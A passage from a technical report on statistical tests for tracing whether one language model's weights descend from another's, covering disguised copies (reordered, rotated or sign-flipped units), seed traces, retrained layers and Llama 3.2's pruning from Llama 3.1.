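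The values are probably not independent, because each column follows the same two models through training. The four weight-row p-values all lie between 0.64 and 0.82, and four independent p-values would fall within a range that narrow only about 2% of the time. Perhaps many of the chance pairings at 100 million tokens were still in place at 18 billion. Dependence would not change the expected number of low values, but the table would contain less evidence than 16 independent trials.

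The control matters most for the two-matching test, because the theorem about reordering guarantees the p-values of the other three tests but not of this one. Four values from one pair of models are weak evidence that the test is reliable. The 141 independent Llama-style pairs are better evidence, and the test's p-values were also spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for those pairs. The OLMo models were also early in training, having seen 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of the two trillion in Llama 2's original training.

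### Two seeds and two datasets

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, varied the starting weights and the data separately. They trained four models with 291 million weights each, one for every combination of two random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random draws) and two datasets (general web text and mathematical web pages).

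MDIR matches residual channels instead of hidden units. It finds the rotation that best maps one model's table of word vectors onto the other's, then solves the assignment problem on the entries of the rotation matrix. If each channel corresponds to the channel with the same index in the other model, the large entries lie on the diagonal.

Pairs with the same seed showed a clear diagonal even though one model was trained on general text and the other on mathematics. Pairs with different seeds showed no significant match, even when they were trained on the same data. However, some attention-layer matrices contained block patterns, which Zhang and Goldstein take as a sign that models trained on the same data may develop similar attention features.

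"No significant match" is a weaker finding here than with an exact test. Zhang and Goldstein bound the p-value by n! · exp(−c²/2), where n is the number of channels and c is the sum of the matched entries. The factor n! accounts for the search over all possible matchings, and it is so large that with 896 channels, c must exceed about 102 before the bound falls below 1.

Another of their experiments shows that c can fail to reach significance even when many channels match. They replaced the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 896 channels, and trained new word vectors starting from zero. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5, which was not significant, yet 110 channels already matched their own index. By the bound given earlier for units in place, the probability of this by chance is at most about 10^−178. Counting the channels in place would therefore be a more sensitive check on the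 pairs with different seeds, although there is no reason to expect a hidden relation between them.

### Similar models with unrelated numbering

A rank correlation near zero indicates that the two models had separate starting points, unless someone has reordered the units. It does not show that the models learned different things, because even if two training runs produced exactly the same 11,008 units, each in its own random order, the rank correlation would typically be within about 0.01 of zero.

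The OLMo models, like the first Llama and Llama 2, are independent models with similar outputs. Their log divergence was lower at all four points than that of any of the four Llama 2 descendants in the earlier table. The comparison is rough because the two families use different vocabularies, and because at 100 million tokens both OLMo models had probably learned little beyond common words and phrases.

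Models that make similar predictions are not necessarily interchangeable. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found that they could tell which model had written a text even when the models were trained on exactly the same data, and that a different random seed could be enough to make their texts distinguishable. Neither result settles whether separately trained networks learn similar individual units, a question that researchers have studied more directly in image networks.

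### When training puts the units in order

The test's p-values depend on training that treats all hidden units alike, but some methods deliberately treat them differently. *MatFormer* (2023) describes a transformer that contains smaller models, so that a developer can extract one to suit a device's memory or speed. Its four model sizes use the first eighth, the first quarter, the first half and all of the hidden units in each layer. Each training step picks one size at random and updates only that model. If all four sizes are equally likely, the first eighth of the units takes part in every step, while the last half takes part in only a quarter of the steps.

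When a model is trained so that its first units form a usable model by themselves, those units should learn the most broadly useful features. If two developers independently trained models this way, both might get similar features in the first eighth of the units and more specialised ones in the last half. The matching would then pair early units with early units, and the rank correlation would be positive even though the models had no shared origin.

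An original calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every unit's partner lies in the same size group but at a random position within it. The groups contain 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of the units, and the rank correlation is 1 minus the sum of the cubes of these shares:

r ≈ 1 − (1/512 + 1/512 + 1/64 + 1/8) ≈ 0.86.

That is an upper limit for sorting by group alone, but a much weaker tendency would be enough to mislead. If only 6% of the units were matched within their group for this reason and the rest were matched at random, r would be about 0.05, which gave a very small p-value in the earlier example with 11,008 units.

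Nobody seems to have run the test on two separately trained MatFormer models, but sparse autoencoders provide direct evidence. These are small networks trained to describe another network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained them so that the first features had to describe the activations without the later ones. They then compared runs with different seeds using the same rank correlation as Zhu and colleagues, and called it orderedness.

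For autoencoders with 4,096 features, trained on activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between seeds averaged almost 0.8. A version that ordered the features only in groups gave a correlation near zero within the first group of 128 features and around 0.5 over longer stretches of the list, as one would expect if training sorts features between groups but not within them. With 4,096 features, Zhu and colleagues' formula would give even a correlation of 0.5 a p-value below 10^−250, although the runs had separate random starts.

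Wang and colleagues also used artificial data in which some features were more common than others, so the correct order was known. Features from their ordered training had an average correlation of 0.734 with that order, compared with 0.016 for ordinary training. Two runs that each recover the correct order will also agree with each other.

In a simpler case, the linear autoencoder, the false positive follows from a theorem by Oren Rippel and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues build on. A linear autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs it without any nonlinear function. If training randomly cuts off the later units, and the units' output directions must be perpendicular and have length 1, the best solution is the data's principal components, the directions of greatest variation, in descending order. Two such networks that reach this solution on the same data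 will have the same directions in the same order, whatever their starting weights. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, so about half the pairs would have a cosine of −1, and the matching would avoid them. If the units in those pairs were instead matched at random, r would still be about 0.5.

This risk arises only when neither model had ordinary training, because the validity theorem requires it of just one of the two. Comparing a MatFormer model with a conventional one is therefore safe. When both models have nested groups, an investigator can compute the rank correlation separately within each group, where training still treats the units alike. If training imposes a strict order on all units, no reordering leaves the training process unchanged, so p-values can't be calculated this way.

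Independent models can also appear related because of the matrix an investigator chooses to compare. In each block of a transformer, one matrix reads from the residual channels and another writes back to them. Their product has one row and one column per channel. According to *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), training makes the diagonal of such products stand out in six families of language models, and independently trained models share this pattern, so it cannot establish descent by itself. If the diagonal entries are large enough, each row will have its largest entry on the diagonal in both models, and matching the rows will give nearly the identity map for almost any trained pair. The theorem does not cover this comparison, because reordering the channels moves the columns of the product as well as its rows. The weight-row test does not have this problem, because reordering hidden units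 moves only the rows of U.

### Traces of the random seed

If training on the same data does not align the numbering of two models' hidden units, the starting weights might remain detectable throughout training. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in how models respond to random input. Even an untrained language model favours some tokens over others, and which tokens it favours depends on the seed.

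In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that the random seed affects which tokens a model favours before training. They tested an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens on random sequences of 1,024 tokens. With seed 42, one token was the top prediction for 6.35% of sequences, and with seed 43, a different token was the top prediction for 10.20%. An even spread would give each token about 0.002%. They trace the effect to the nonlinear functions in the MLP layers, which push the internal vectors for different inputs towards a common direction determined by the seed, and to attention, which strengthens the push by averaging over tokens.

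Training nearly erases these preferences. Tong and colleagues took the tokens with the strongest initial bias and compared their probabilities on 10,000 random sequences before and after training. The average rank correlation was only about 0.006, but it levelled off above the random baseline.

A correlation that small is useful only when combined with many others. The SeedPrints test feeds both models the same random vectors and finds the output coordinates with the lowest average values in each model. For every coordinate on both lists, it computes Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of inputs the two models put in the same order. It then tests whether these correlations are higher than those from two tables of random noise, and reports a shared origin if the p-value is below 0.01.

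Tong and colleagues trained four 12-layer models on the same roughly 10 billion tokens of web text. The models also saw the data in the same order, which makes this a stricter control than the OLMo experiment. The table gives p-values from a rank-based version of the test, applied to the models' final hidden vectors.

| Seed of starting weights | Trained model from the same seed, p | Trained model from another seed, p |
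|---|---|---|
| 42 | 6.3 × 10^−8 | 0.337 (seed 123) |
| 123 | 1.4 × 10^−5 | 0.486 (seed 1000) |
| 1000 | 0.0028 | 0.096 (seed 2000) |
| 2000 | 1.3 × 10^−9 | 0.287 (seed 42) |

Tong and colleagues could also link the seed-1000 model to its descendant after further training on computer code. The descendant's p-value against the seed-1000 model was about 10^−69, compared with 0.83 for a seed-123 model given the same further training. Four other methods for tracing models missed the true descendant at their usual threshold.

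These p-values have a weaker basis than those from reordering. The random-noise tables only approximate a pair of unrelated models, and the correlations for different coordinates come from the same inputs, so they may not be independent. Tong and colleagues advise against treating 10^−260 as stronger evidence than 10^−20. The test also becomes less sensitive after long training. Its p-value for Code Llama and Llama 2 is 0.002, while matching hidden units gives the floor value of 10^−308. Matching is the more sensitive choice when the weights of both models are available and the models have the same shape.

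Both the seed traces and the diagonal in Zhang and Goldstein's experiment complicate accusations of copying. Two developers who used the same architecture, initialization code and default seed could produce models with the same starting weights, even if neither copied the other's trained weights. Tong and colleagues note that seeds have no clear copyright status. The cosines between rows with the same index could help distinguish copying from a shared seed, because they stay near 0.99 in ordinary fine-tuning but would probably be much lower between two full training runs from the same random start.

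## A copy whose units have been reordered or rotated

Row-by-row cosines and the rank correlation both depend on the copy keeping its units in their original order. Anyone with the weights can reorder the units in seconds, without affecting the output, by applying one random permutation to the rows of G, the rows of U and the columns of D in each block.

Suppose B is an exact copy of a five-unit layer A, except that A's units 1 to 5 are at positions 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4. Every unit has a cosine of 1 with its partner, so the optimal matching is (3, 5, 1, 2, 4). This gives Σd² = 4 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 22 and r = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. In a full-size layer, a random shuffle brings r close to zero, as for independent models.

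However, the matched similarity is still 1, far higher than any pair of independent models would produce. An investigator who checks the cosines as well as the positions would immediately detect the reordering. Rotating the residual channels also removes this evidence from the weight rows.

### Rotating the residual channels

Each block of a transformer reads a vector of residual channels, computes an update from it and adds the update back. In a rotated model, every channel is a mixture of all the original channels. The vector x in the original model becomes xR, where R is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. To keep the output the same, the person making the copy multiplies every matrix that writes to the channels by R and every matrix that reads from them by the inverse of R.

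The normalisation step before each block complicates this. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each channel by a learned gain. A rotation doesn't affect the division, because it leaves the vector's length unchanged, but each gain belongs to a particular channel. Zhu and colleagues solve this by moving the gains into the next matrix. The gate matrix, for example, becomes

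G′ = G diag(γ) R diag(1/γ′),

where diag(γ) has the old gains on its diagonal and γ′ is any list of new, non-zero gains. They prove that the whole model's output does not change.

A two-channel example shows how rotation changes a weight row. Suppose the vector after division is (1, 2), the gains are (2, 1) and a unit's gate row is (3, 1). The gains scale the vector to (2, 2), so the gate value is 2·3 + 2·1 = 8. A quarter turn changes the vector after division to (−2, 1). Multiplying the gate row by the gains gives (6, 1), which the same turn changes to (−1, 6). With new gains of 1, the gate value is still 2 + 6 = 8, but the cosine between the stored rows (3, 1) and (−1, 6) is only 0.16. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation would bring the cosine close to zero.

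The activation-row test still detects a copy that has only been rotated, because every hidden unit keeps its gate and up values. Zhu and colleagues therefore combine six changes: reordering the hidden units, reordering the channels, rotating the channels, rotating the attention layers' query and key matrices, replacing the gains, and rescaling the MLP matrices. The table compares Llama 2 7B with ordinary and disguised models.

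| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Weight rows, p | Activation rows, p | Two-matching test | HuRef scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | yes | floor | floor | floor | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 |
| Nous-Hermes | yes | floor | floor | floor | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Llama 7B | no | 0.595 | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.09, 0.03, 0.04 |
| AmberChat | no | 0.460 | 0.279 | 0.941 | 0.13, −0.01, 0.02 |
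| OpenLLaMA | no | 0.357 | 0.703 | 0.286 | 0.11, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B, disguised | yes | 0.517 | 0.323 | floor | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5, disguised | yes | 0.688 | 0.857 | floor | 0.16, 0.09, 0.10 |
| Nous-Hermes, disguised | yes | 0.772 | 0.240 | floor | 0.03, 0.07, 0.11 |

The disguised Llama 2 makes exactly the same predictions as the original, but neither its weight rows nor its activation rows show any relation to the original's. Only the two-matching test detects all three disguised models.

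The last column shows results for HuRef, which Boyi Zeng and colleagues designed to withstand simple disguises. It compares products of matrices in which a reordering or rotation should cancel, such as E W_Qᵀ W_K Eᵀ. Here E is the table of word vectors, W_Q and W_K are a block's query and key matrices, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The new gains sit between the rotations and keep them from cancelling, so the disguised models score about the same as independent ones.

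HuRef looks repairable, because the gains are in the model file. An investigator can put them back into the product:

E diag(γ) W_Qᵀ W_K diag(γ) Eᵀ.

Substituting the rotated matrices and new gains into this formula gives the original product. This calculation was done for this report, and Zhu and colleagues did not test it.

### The two-matching test

For the two-matching test, Zhu and colleagues run text from WikiText-103 through both models and record two activation rows for each hidden unit, one with its gate values g_i·x and one with its up values u_i·x. They match the units once by gate values and once by up values, then compute the Spearman correlation between the two matchings.

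The test works because a unit's gate row and up row have to move together. If a unit moves to position 900, the gate and up matchings both pair the old unit with unit 900. In the five-unit example, both matchings are (3, 5, 1, 2, 4), so the correlation between them is 1, although each has a correlation of −0.1 with the identity map. Rotating the channels has no effect, because the test uses activation rows. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that, in general, reordering the gate rows separately from the up rows changes the output.

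When the two matchings differ on some units, r still depends on how the units are numbered, as it does in the comparison with the identity map. The number of units on which the matchings agree would be a better statistic because it doesn't depend on the numbering.

The reordering theorem does not guarantee that the result is a valid p-value. It applies to each matching separately, but reordering one model changes both matchings in the same way, so the theorem does not imply anything about how often they should agree. If two independent models learned the same units, with similar gate values and similar up values, the matchings would agree and the result would be tiny. The test relies on independent models not learning the same units in practice.

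The 141 independent Llama-style pairs gave p-values close to uniform, for individual blocks as well as for whole models. All 69 dependent pairs reached the p-value floor. These results support using thresholds such as 0.05 or 0.01, but 141 pairs are too few to show how often a value like 10^−20 would occur by chance, since the smallest of 141 uniform values is typically around 0.007. This hardly matters for a full copy, whose p-value is far below that range, but an intermediate value from a partial copy would be harder to interpret.

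### Retrained layers

Replacing a layer disguises a copy more thoroughly. Zhu and colleagues did this with each of the 32 MLP layers of Vicuna 7B v1.5, one at a time. They created a new gated MLP with random weights and twice as many hidden units, then trained it for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random Gaussian inputs. They ran the two-matching test between the new layer and the corresponding layer of Llama 2 7B.

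The test still detected the relation in every layer. The p-value was below 10^−308 in 30 of the 32 layers, and the lowest was 10^−614, in layer 3. Zhu and colleagues report logarithms, which allows values below the usual floor. Layer 32 gave 10^−174 and layer 31 gave 10^−26. Training also failed to reproduce layer 31 well, leaving a final error of 2.3, compared with 0.012 or less for every other layer. Detection seems to depend on how closely the new layer imitates the old one.

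These tiny p-values correspond to fairly moderate agreement. If the correlation covers only the 11,008 original units, a p-value of 10^−614 corresponds to an r of about 0.48, and 10^−26 to about 0.10. If it also covers the rows of zeros that Zhu and colleagues add when two layers differ in width, the values are about 0.35 and 0.07. Even in the best case, the two matchings probably agree on no more than about half of the units.

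The new layers inherit no weights from the old ones, so each new layer, taken alone, is independent of the layer it imitates under the rule that Zhu and colleagues apply to distilled students. Yet the test gives 10^−479 for the first layer. A positive result can therefore reflect either copied weights or close imitation of a layer's function.

This distinction may matter less than it seems in a dispute over copying, because a positive result would still suggest that someone had access to the inside of the original model. Training such a replacement requires the old layer, or at least its inputs and outputs, which a competitor who sees only the model's text does not have. The new layer is also useful only in a model with the same residual channels, or a known rotation of them.

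Ordinary distillation is different because the student learns only from the teacher's final outputs. The retraining experiment does not show whether the two-matching test could flag such a student. *Training Leaves Traces* offers indirect evidence from another weight-based measure, on which its small distilled language models scored about 0.002 against their teachers, compared with at least 0.855 for true descendants.

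### Extending the test to GPT-2

GPT-2's MLP layers have no gates, so the two-matching test does not apply directly. Zhu and colleagues instead train a separate gated MLP to imitate each model's first MLP layer, using 30,000 steps on random Gaussian inputs, and then compare the two gated MLPs.

| Pair | Related? | Two-matching test, first layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT2_PMC | yes | 3.0 × 10^−61 |
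| GPT-2 and artgpt2tox | yes | 1.0 × 10^−75 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | yes | 1.1 × 10^−63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B | yes | 2.0 × 10^−70 |
| The first GPT and GPT-2 | no | 0.359 |
| The first GPT and DistilGPT2 | no | 0.770 |
| The first GPT and Llama 3.2 1B | no | 0.481 |

Both layers in the GPT-2 comparisons are newly trained substitutes with no copied weights, so their agreement comes entirely from the similarity of the functions they imitate. This agreement also shows that training a gated MLP on the same function from a random start tends to produce many of the same units. Three independent pairs are too few to establish how often this version of the test gives false alarms.

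Zhu and colleagues class DistilGPT2, a distilled version of GPT-2, as related to GPT-2. By their definition, this is correct only if DistilGPT2's training started from some of GPT-2's weights rather than random ones.

### Finding the rotation from the word vectors

Another approach is to estimate the rotation and undo it. Zhu and colleagues tried this by finding the rotation that best mapped a weight matrix of one model onto the corresponding matrix of the other. They abandoned this approach because the procedure also aligned independent models. A rotation of 4,096 channels has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, so a good fit to a single matrix is weak evidence that one model is a copy of the other.

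MDIR, the method of Zhang and Goldstein, also fits a rotation, but then tests whether the rotation has a special form. Let E and E′ be the two models' tables of word vectors, with one row for each token they share and one column for each of n channels. MDIR finds the rotation X that minimises the squared distance between E′ and EXᵀ. Rotating a word vector doesn't change its length, so this is the same as maximising the dot product of E′ and EXᵀ.

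MDIR computes the solution from the n × n matrix A = E′ᵀE. The entry in row i and column j of A is the dot product, over all shared tokens, of channel i in the second model and channel j in the first. The polar decomposition of A is a rotation multiplied by a stretch, and MDIR keeps only the rotation, Ũ. If the second model is a copy with its channels reordered by a permutation matrix P, then A = P(EᵀE). Since EᵀE is a pure stretch, Ũ is exactly P, even if the channels are strongly correlated.

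MDIR then solves the assignment problem on the entries of Ũ. The matched entries sum to c, which equals n for an exact copy, even if someone has reordered its channels.

To turn c into a p-value, Zhang and Goldstein assume that Ũ is a uniformly random rotation if the models are independent. For any matching fixed in advance, the total of the matched entries then has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1, however many channels there are. The probability that it reaches c is roughly exp(−c²/2). Multiplying by n!, to allow for the search over matchings, gives the bound used earlier:

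p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2).

This bound is approximate because Zhang and Goldstein derive the exponential term for very large n and set the remaining error to zero. They also assume, when proving that the rotation is uniformly random, that one model's word vectors consist of independent Gaussian numbers, which is typical before training but not after. These approximations hardly matter when the bound is 10^−4,750, but they could matter when it is near a threshold.

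### The new-tokenizer run

Zhang and Goldstein's run with a new vocabulary for Qwen2.5-0.5B shows how much the bound gives up by allowing for every matching.

| Training tokens | c | Channels in place, of 896 | Bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | 110 | not significant |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 828 | 10^−4,750 |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | 896 | 10^−11,813 |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 896 | 10^−20,806 |

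The new word vectors contain nothing from the old ones, but they feed into blocks already trained as part of Qwen2.5. These blocks use particular information from particular channels, so training gradually moves the new vectors into the old layout.

At 1.64 billion tokens, c is 94.5, so c²/2 is about 4,465, while the natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,199. The bound is therefore about e^734, far above 1. A rough calculation suggests that two unrelated models would have a c of around 90, so 94.5 is hardly unusual.

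The positions of the matched channels lead to a different conclusion. If the other 786 channels scatter at random, the rank correlation is about 110/896, or 0.12. Spearman's formula then gives t ≈ 3.7 and a p-value of about 1 in 10,000. The number of channels in place is even stronger evidence, given the earlier bound of 10^−178.

MDIR ignores position so that it can detect reordered copies, which is why its p-value includes the factor n!. An investigator with no reason to suspect reordering can choose the identity map in advance and drop the factor. A sum of 6 along Ũ's diagonal would then be enough for a p-value of about 1.5 × 10^−8.

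### Noise and general rotations

Adding noise is a poor way to hide a copy from MDIR. Zhang and Goldstein added Gaussian noise to the word vectors of Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama 3.2 3B. When the noise was as large as the weights themselves, the ordinary cosine with the original fell to 0.707, but c was still more than 99% of its maximum. That much noise also made the models useless. Qwen's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MDIR still works because it estimates the rotation from many thousands of word vectors, so the errors largely average out.

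A general rotation is harder to detect. If someone mixes all the channels, Ũ doesn't resemble a permutation, and the first step gives no significant result. MDIR then applies the rotation it computed from the word vectors to other matrices, such as those in the attention layers, and checks whether they line up. This is a fairer test than the one Zhu and colleagues abandoned, because the rotation comes from one set of weights and the check uses another. Zhang and Goldstein did not include a rotated copy in their robustness experiments, and they acknowledge that some combinations of changes could escape detection.

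HuRef reached 99.2% accuracy on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for tracing models, despite its weakness against changed gains. MDIR's perfect score there therefore doesn't prove that it can handle such changes.

### Comparisons that need no unit matching

Some methods avoid the problem of order by comparing quantities that reordering doesn't change. The centred residual signatures in *Training Leaves Traces* use the products of writing and reading matrices whose diagonals stand out after training. For D and U, the product is

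DU = D₁u₁ + D₂u₂ + … + D_hu_h,

where each term is a unit's column of D multiplied by its up row. The order of the units drops out of the sum, and so does any rescaling of u_i that D_i reverses.

The method subtracts the average diagonal entry from each diagonal entry to remove the diagonal pattern that independently trained models share. It then takes the cosine between the two models' remaining values and averages it over blocks. In small GPT-2-style models, this centring reduced the average similarity of independent pairs from 0.027 to 0.0015.

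The chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 against the base model, Vicuna scored 0.996 and Code Llama scored 0.336. Seven independent models all scored within 0.0004 of zero. Shuffling the hidden units of fine-tuned models changed their scores by less than 10^−7, while the ordinary cosine between weights fell by more than 93%. The statistical guarantee is modest because it comes from comparison with known independent models, and with seven of them the smallest possible p-value is 1/8.

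Rotating the residual channels would destroy the similarity, as *Training Leaves Traces* acknowledges. Zhu and colleagues prove that this rotation preserves the output of a Llama-style model exactly if the model's learned gains are moved into the next matrix. *Training Leaves Traces* is therefore wrong to argue that the rotation is not a practical threat to these models because the gains make it change the output. The signature would probably miss all three of the disguised models that Zhu and colleagues made.

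Rotation does not change a matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space in different directions. *SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues. Reordering a model's channels or using random matrices to mix the coordinates within each attention head barely changed the fingerprint.

Other methods compare activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs, then compares the resulting tables for the two models. Reordering or rotating the units doesn't change these tables. But CKA can be high for unrelated models when there are few inputs and many channels. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 for unrelated data with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost at right angles, so both tables look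 like the identity matrix. REEF, a well-known tracing method based on CKA, uses 200 inputs. Zhang and Goldstein found that it gave similarities above 0.9 for some layers of the unrelated models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. A debiased version of CKA largely corrects the problem.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, use a technique from brain imaging to find 64 groups of channels in each model that tend to be active together. They then correlate the activity of every group in one model with that of every group in the other, and use the highest correlation as the score. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the score was 0.949. Reordering the channels leaves the groups intact, but a rotation mixes channels from different groups, so robustness to reordering does not guarantee robustness to rotation. The score is the highest of 4,096 correlations, some of which will be high by chance. Liu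 and colleagues also report strong agreement between Qwen models of different sizes, so the method may identify a family of similarly trained models and not only shared weights.

### Channels with reversed signs

RMSNorm allows another way to disguise a copy, which ordinary matching handles badly. Because RMSNorm divides by the root-mean-square size without subtracting an average, someone can reverse the sign of any residual channel and compensate in the matrices that read from it and write to it. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that the full set of such changes is every reordering combined with every choice of signs, provided that channels are not mixed together and the gains stay where they are. LayerNorm, the older alternative used in GPT-2, subtracts the average, so the signs can only be reversed all at once.

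A channel with a reversed sign has a correlation of −1 with its true partner, so an algorithm that maximises total correlation will pair it with almost any other channel instead. Sweeney proves that if the channels are uncorrelated and at least two have reversed signs, the share of correct pairs cannot exceed the share of channels with unchanged signs, no matter how much data is available. In tests on models with 7 and 8 billion weights whose channels were given random signs, ordinary matching recovered just under 50% of the channels.

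The solution is to match on the absolute value of each correlation and then read off its sign. This recovered every channel from the same data.

The methods described earlier could use the same correction. Reversing the sign of every channel would turn MDIR's Ũ from the identity matrix into its negative. The best total of matched entries would then be close to 0, although the later step that checks other matrices might still detect the copy. Multiplying all of U and D by −1 reverses the sign of every up row without changing the output. The matching by gate values would still find the right partners, but the matching by up values would not, so the two-matching test would probably miss the copy. Zhu and colleagues allow any non-zero scaling factor in their disguise but do not say whether they tried negative ones. Using absolute values for the up matching should let the test detect such copies.

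Reversed signs may also explain why the retrained layers showed only moderate agreement. A new unit can imitate an old one equally well if the signs of its up row and its column of D are both reversed. From a random start, about half of the successful imitations should have reversed signs, which would limit r to around 0.5.

### Moving tools between models

Sweeney is mainly interested in moving research tools, such as steering vectors and LoRA adapters, from one model to another. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual channels to change a model's behaviour, such as how often it refuses requests. A LoRA adapter is a small set of weight changes that fine-tunes a model for a task. Both are tied to particular channels, so they stop working properly if the channels have moved or changed sign.

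Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones. He then made a copy of the model with reordered channels and random signs, and moved the adapter to the copy in three ways.

| Adapter on the altered copy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.525 |
| Adapter unchanged | 0.622 |
| Correct order, signs ignored | 0.523 |
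| Correct order and signs | 0.944 |

The accuracy on the original model was 0.945. Matching the order of the units but not their signs made the adapter useless, because about half of its changes had the wrong sign.

The same applies to published lists of important channels. In one test, Sweeney reordered the channels of Llama 2 and identified the ten most strongly associated with refusing requests. After he mapped the indices back to the original order, all ten matched the original list. Other researchers can therefore reproduce a finding such as "channel 17 controls refusal" only if they have the exact weights it came from, or a map from their copy's channel order to the original.

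For ordinary fine-tuned models, the identity map is usually the best choice, because a fitted matching adds errors when the units have not moved. Sweeney found that 96.2% to 100% of channels still matched their own index across several families. When he moved tools between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, keeping the original indices generally worked at least as well as fitting a new one-to-one matching. The difference was largest for a sparse autoencoder, whose reconstruction error was 0.673 with the identity map and 0.942 with the fitted order and signs.

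The share of channels in place can also help identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and all of its channels matched that model's by index. The share was 91.5% for a sibling, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and 0.2% for the earlier Qwen2-1.5B. The p-values for the two Qwen2.5 models would both be tiny, but the shares distinguish the parent from the sibling.

Models from separate training runs are much harder to match. Between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, every one-to-one map Sweeney tried predicted new activations worse than using the average would. In the smaller 0.5B versions, only 28 of 896 channels kept the same partner and sign across three kinds of text. Ten of those pairs had opposite signs. He tested these ten by changing one channel at a time and comparing the effects on the two models' outputs. With the largest changes, the average correlation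 between the effects was 0.185 when he accounted for the reversed sign and −0.010 when he ignored it. These correlations are low, but they suggest that a few individual channels play similar roles in both models.

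## Llama 3.2 models pruned from Llama 3.1

Instead of training a small model from scratch, a developer can prune a larger one by removing whole blocks, hidden units or residual channels, then training what remains to recover the lost ability. *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta's announcement of that model family, reports that Meta made the two smallest models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, then training the pruned models to reproduce the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The announcement does not list which parts Meta removed, but comparing hidden units between the pruned and original models recovers much of that information.

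| Model | Blocks | Residual channels | Hidden units per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 |

These model pairs have no identity map between their units. Unit 10,000 of a block in the 8B model has no unit with the same index in the 3B model, and unit 17 of the 3B model could have come from almost anywhere in the original layer. Block 15 of the 3B model may not come from block 15 of the 8B model either. Cosine similarity cannot compare their weight rows directly, because the rows have 4,096 entries in the 8B model and 3,072 in the 3B model. Activation rows can still be compared, because their length depends only on the number of tokens.

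### Layers of unequal width

The assignment problem can also be solved for a rectangular table. In this invented example, a layer with three units (S1 to S3) was pruned from a layer with five (L1 to L5).

| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| S2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| S3 | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

The optimal matching pairs S1 with L2, S2 with L4 and S3 with L5, for a total of 2.44. L1 and L3 have no partner, so the developer probably removed them. A rectangular assignment solver finds this matching directly. Zhu and colleagues instead pad the narrower layer with rows of zeros to give both layers the same number of rows. The cosine of a zero row is undefined, so the program has to set it to 0. The zero rows then add nothing to the total, whichever units they are paired with, so the real units get the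 same partners as with the rectangular solver.

Padding can still distort the rank correlation. For Llama 3.2 3B it adds 6,144 identical rows, about 43% of the total, and the solver has to break the ties among them. If it assigns the leftover units in numerical order when matching by both gate values and up values, the two matchings would nearly agree on the padded rows even if the layers were unrelated, and r would be about 0.43. Most of the block pairs that Zhu and colleagues tested gave no match, so their program evidently avoided this problem. It is safer to leave the padded rows out when repeating the calculation.

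Zhu and colleagues restrict their exact tests to models of the same shape, but the rank correlation could be extended to pruned layers. In the example, the partners of S1, S2 and S3 have indices 2, 4 and 5. These are in increasing order, so replacing them with their ranks, 1, 2 and 3, gives r = 1. If the models were independent, every order of the partners would be equally likely, so the p-value would be as valid as for layers of equal width. The extension works only if the developer keeps the surviving units in their original order.

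For the Llama 3.2 models, Zhu and colleagues used the two-matching test, which needs neither an identity map nor a preserved order.

### Testing every pair of blocks

To find out which blocks Meta kept, Zhu and colleagues tested every block of the large model against every block of the small one. They counted two blocks as matched if the p-value was below 10^−4. The 3B model required 32 × 28 = 896 tests. If no blocks were related, the expected number of false matches would be 896 × 10^−4, or about 0.09, with roughly a 9% chance of at least one. The 1B model required 512 tests, for which the expected number is about 0.05.

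All 28 blocks of Llama 3.2 3B matched exactly one block of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Blocks of Llama 3.2 3B | Matching blocks of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1–10 |
| 11–15 | 12–16 |
| 16–20 | 18–22 |
| 21–25 | 24–28 |
| 26–28 | 30–32 |

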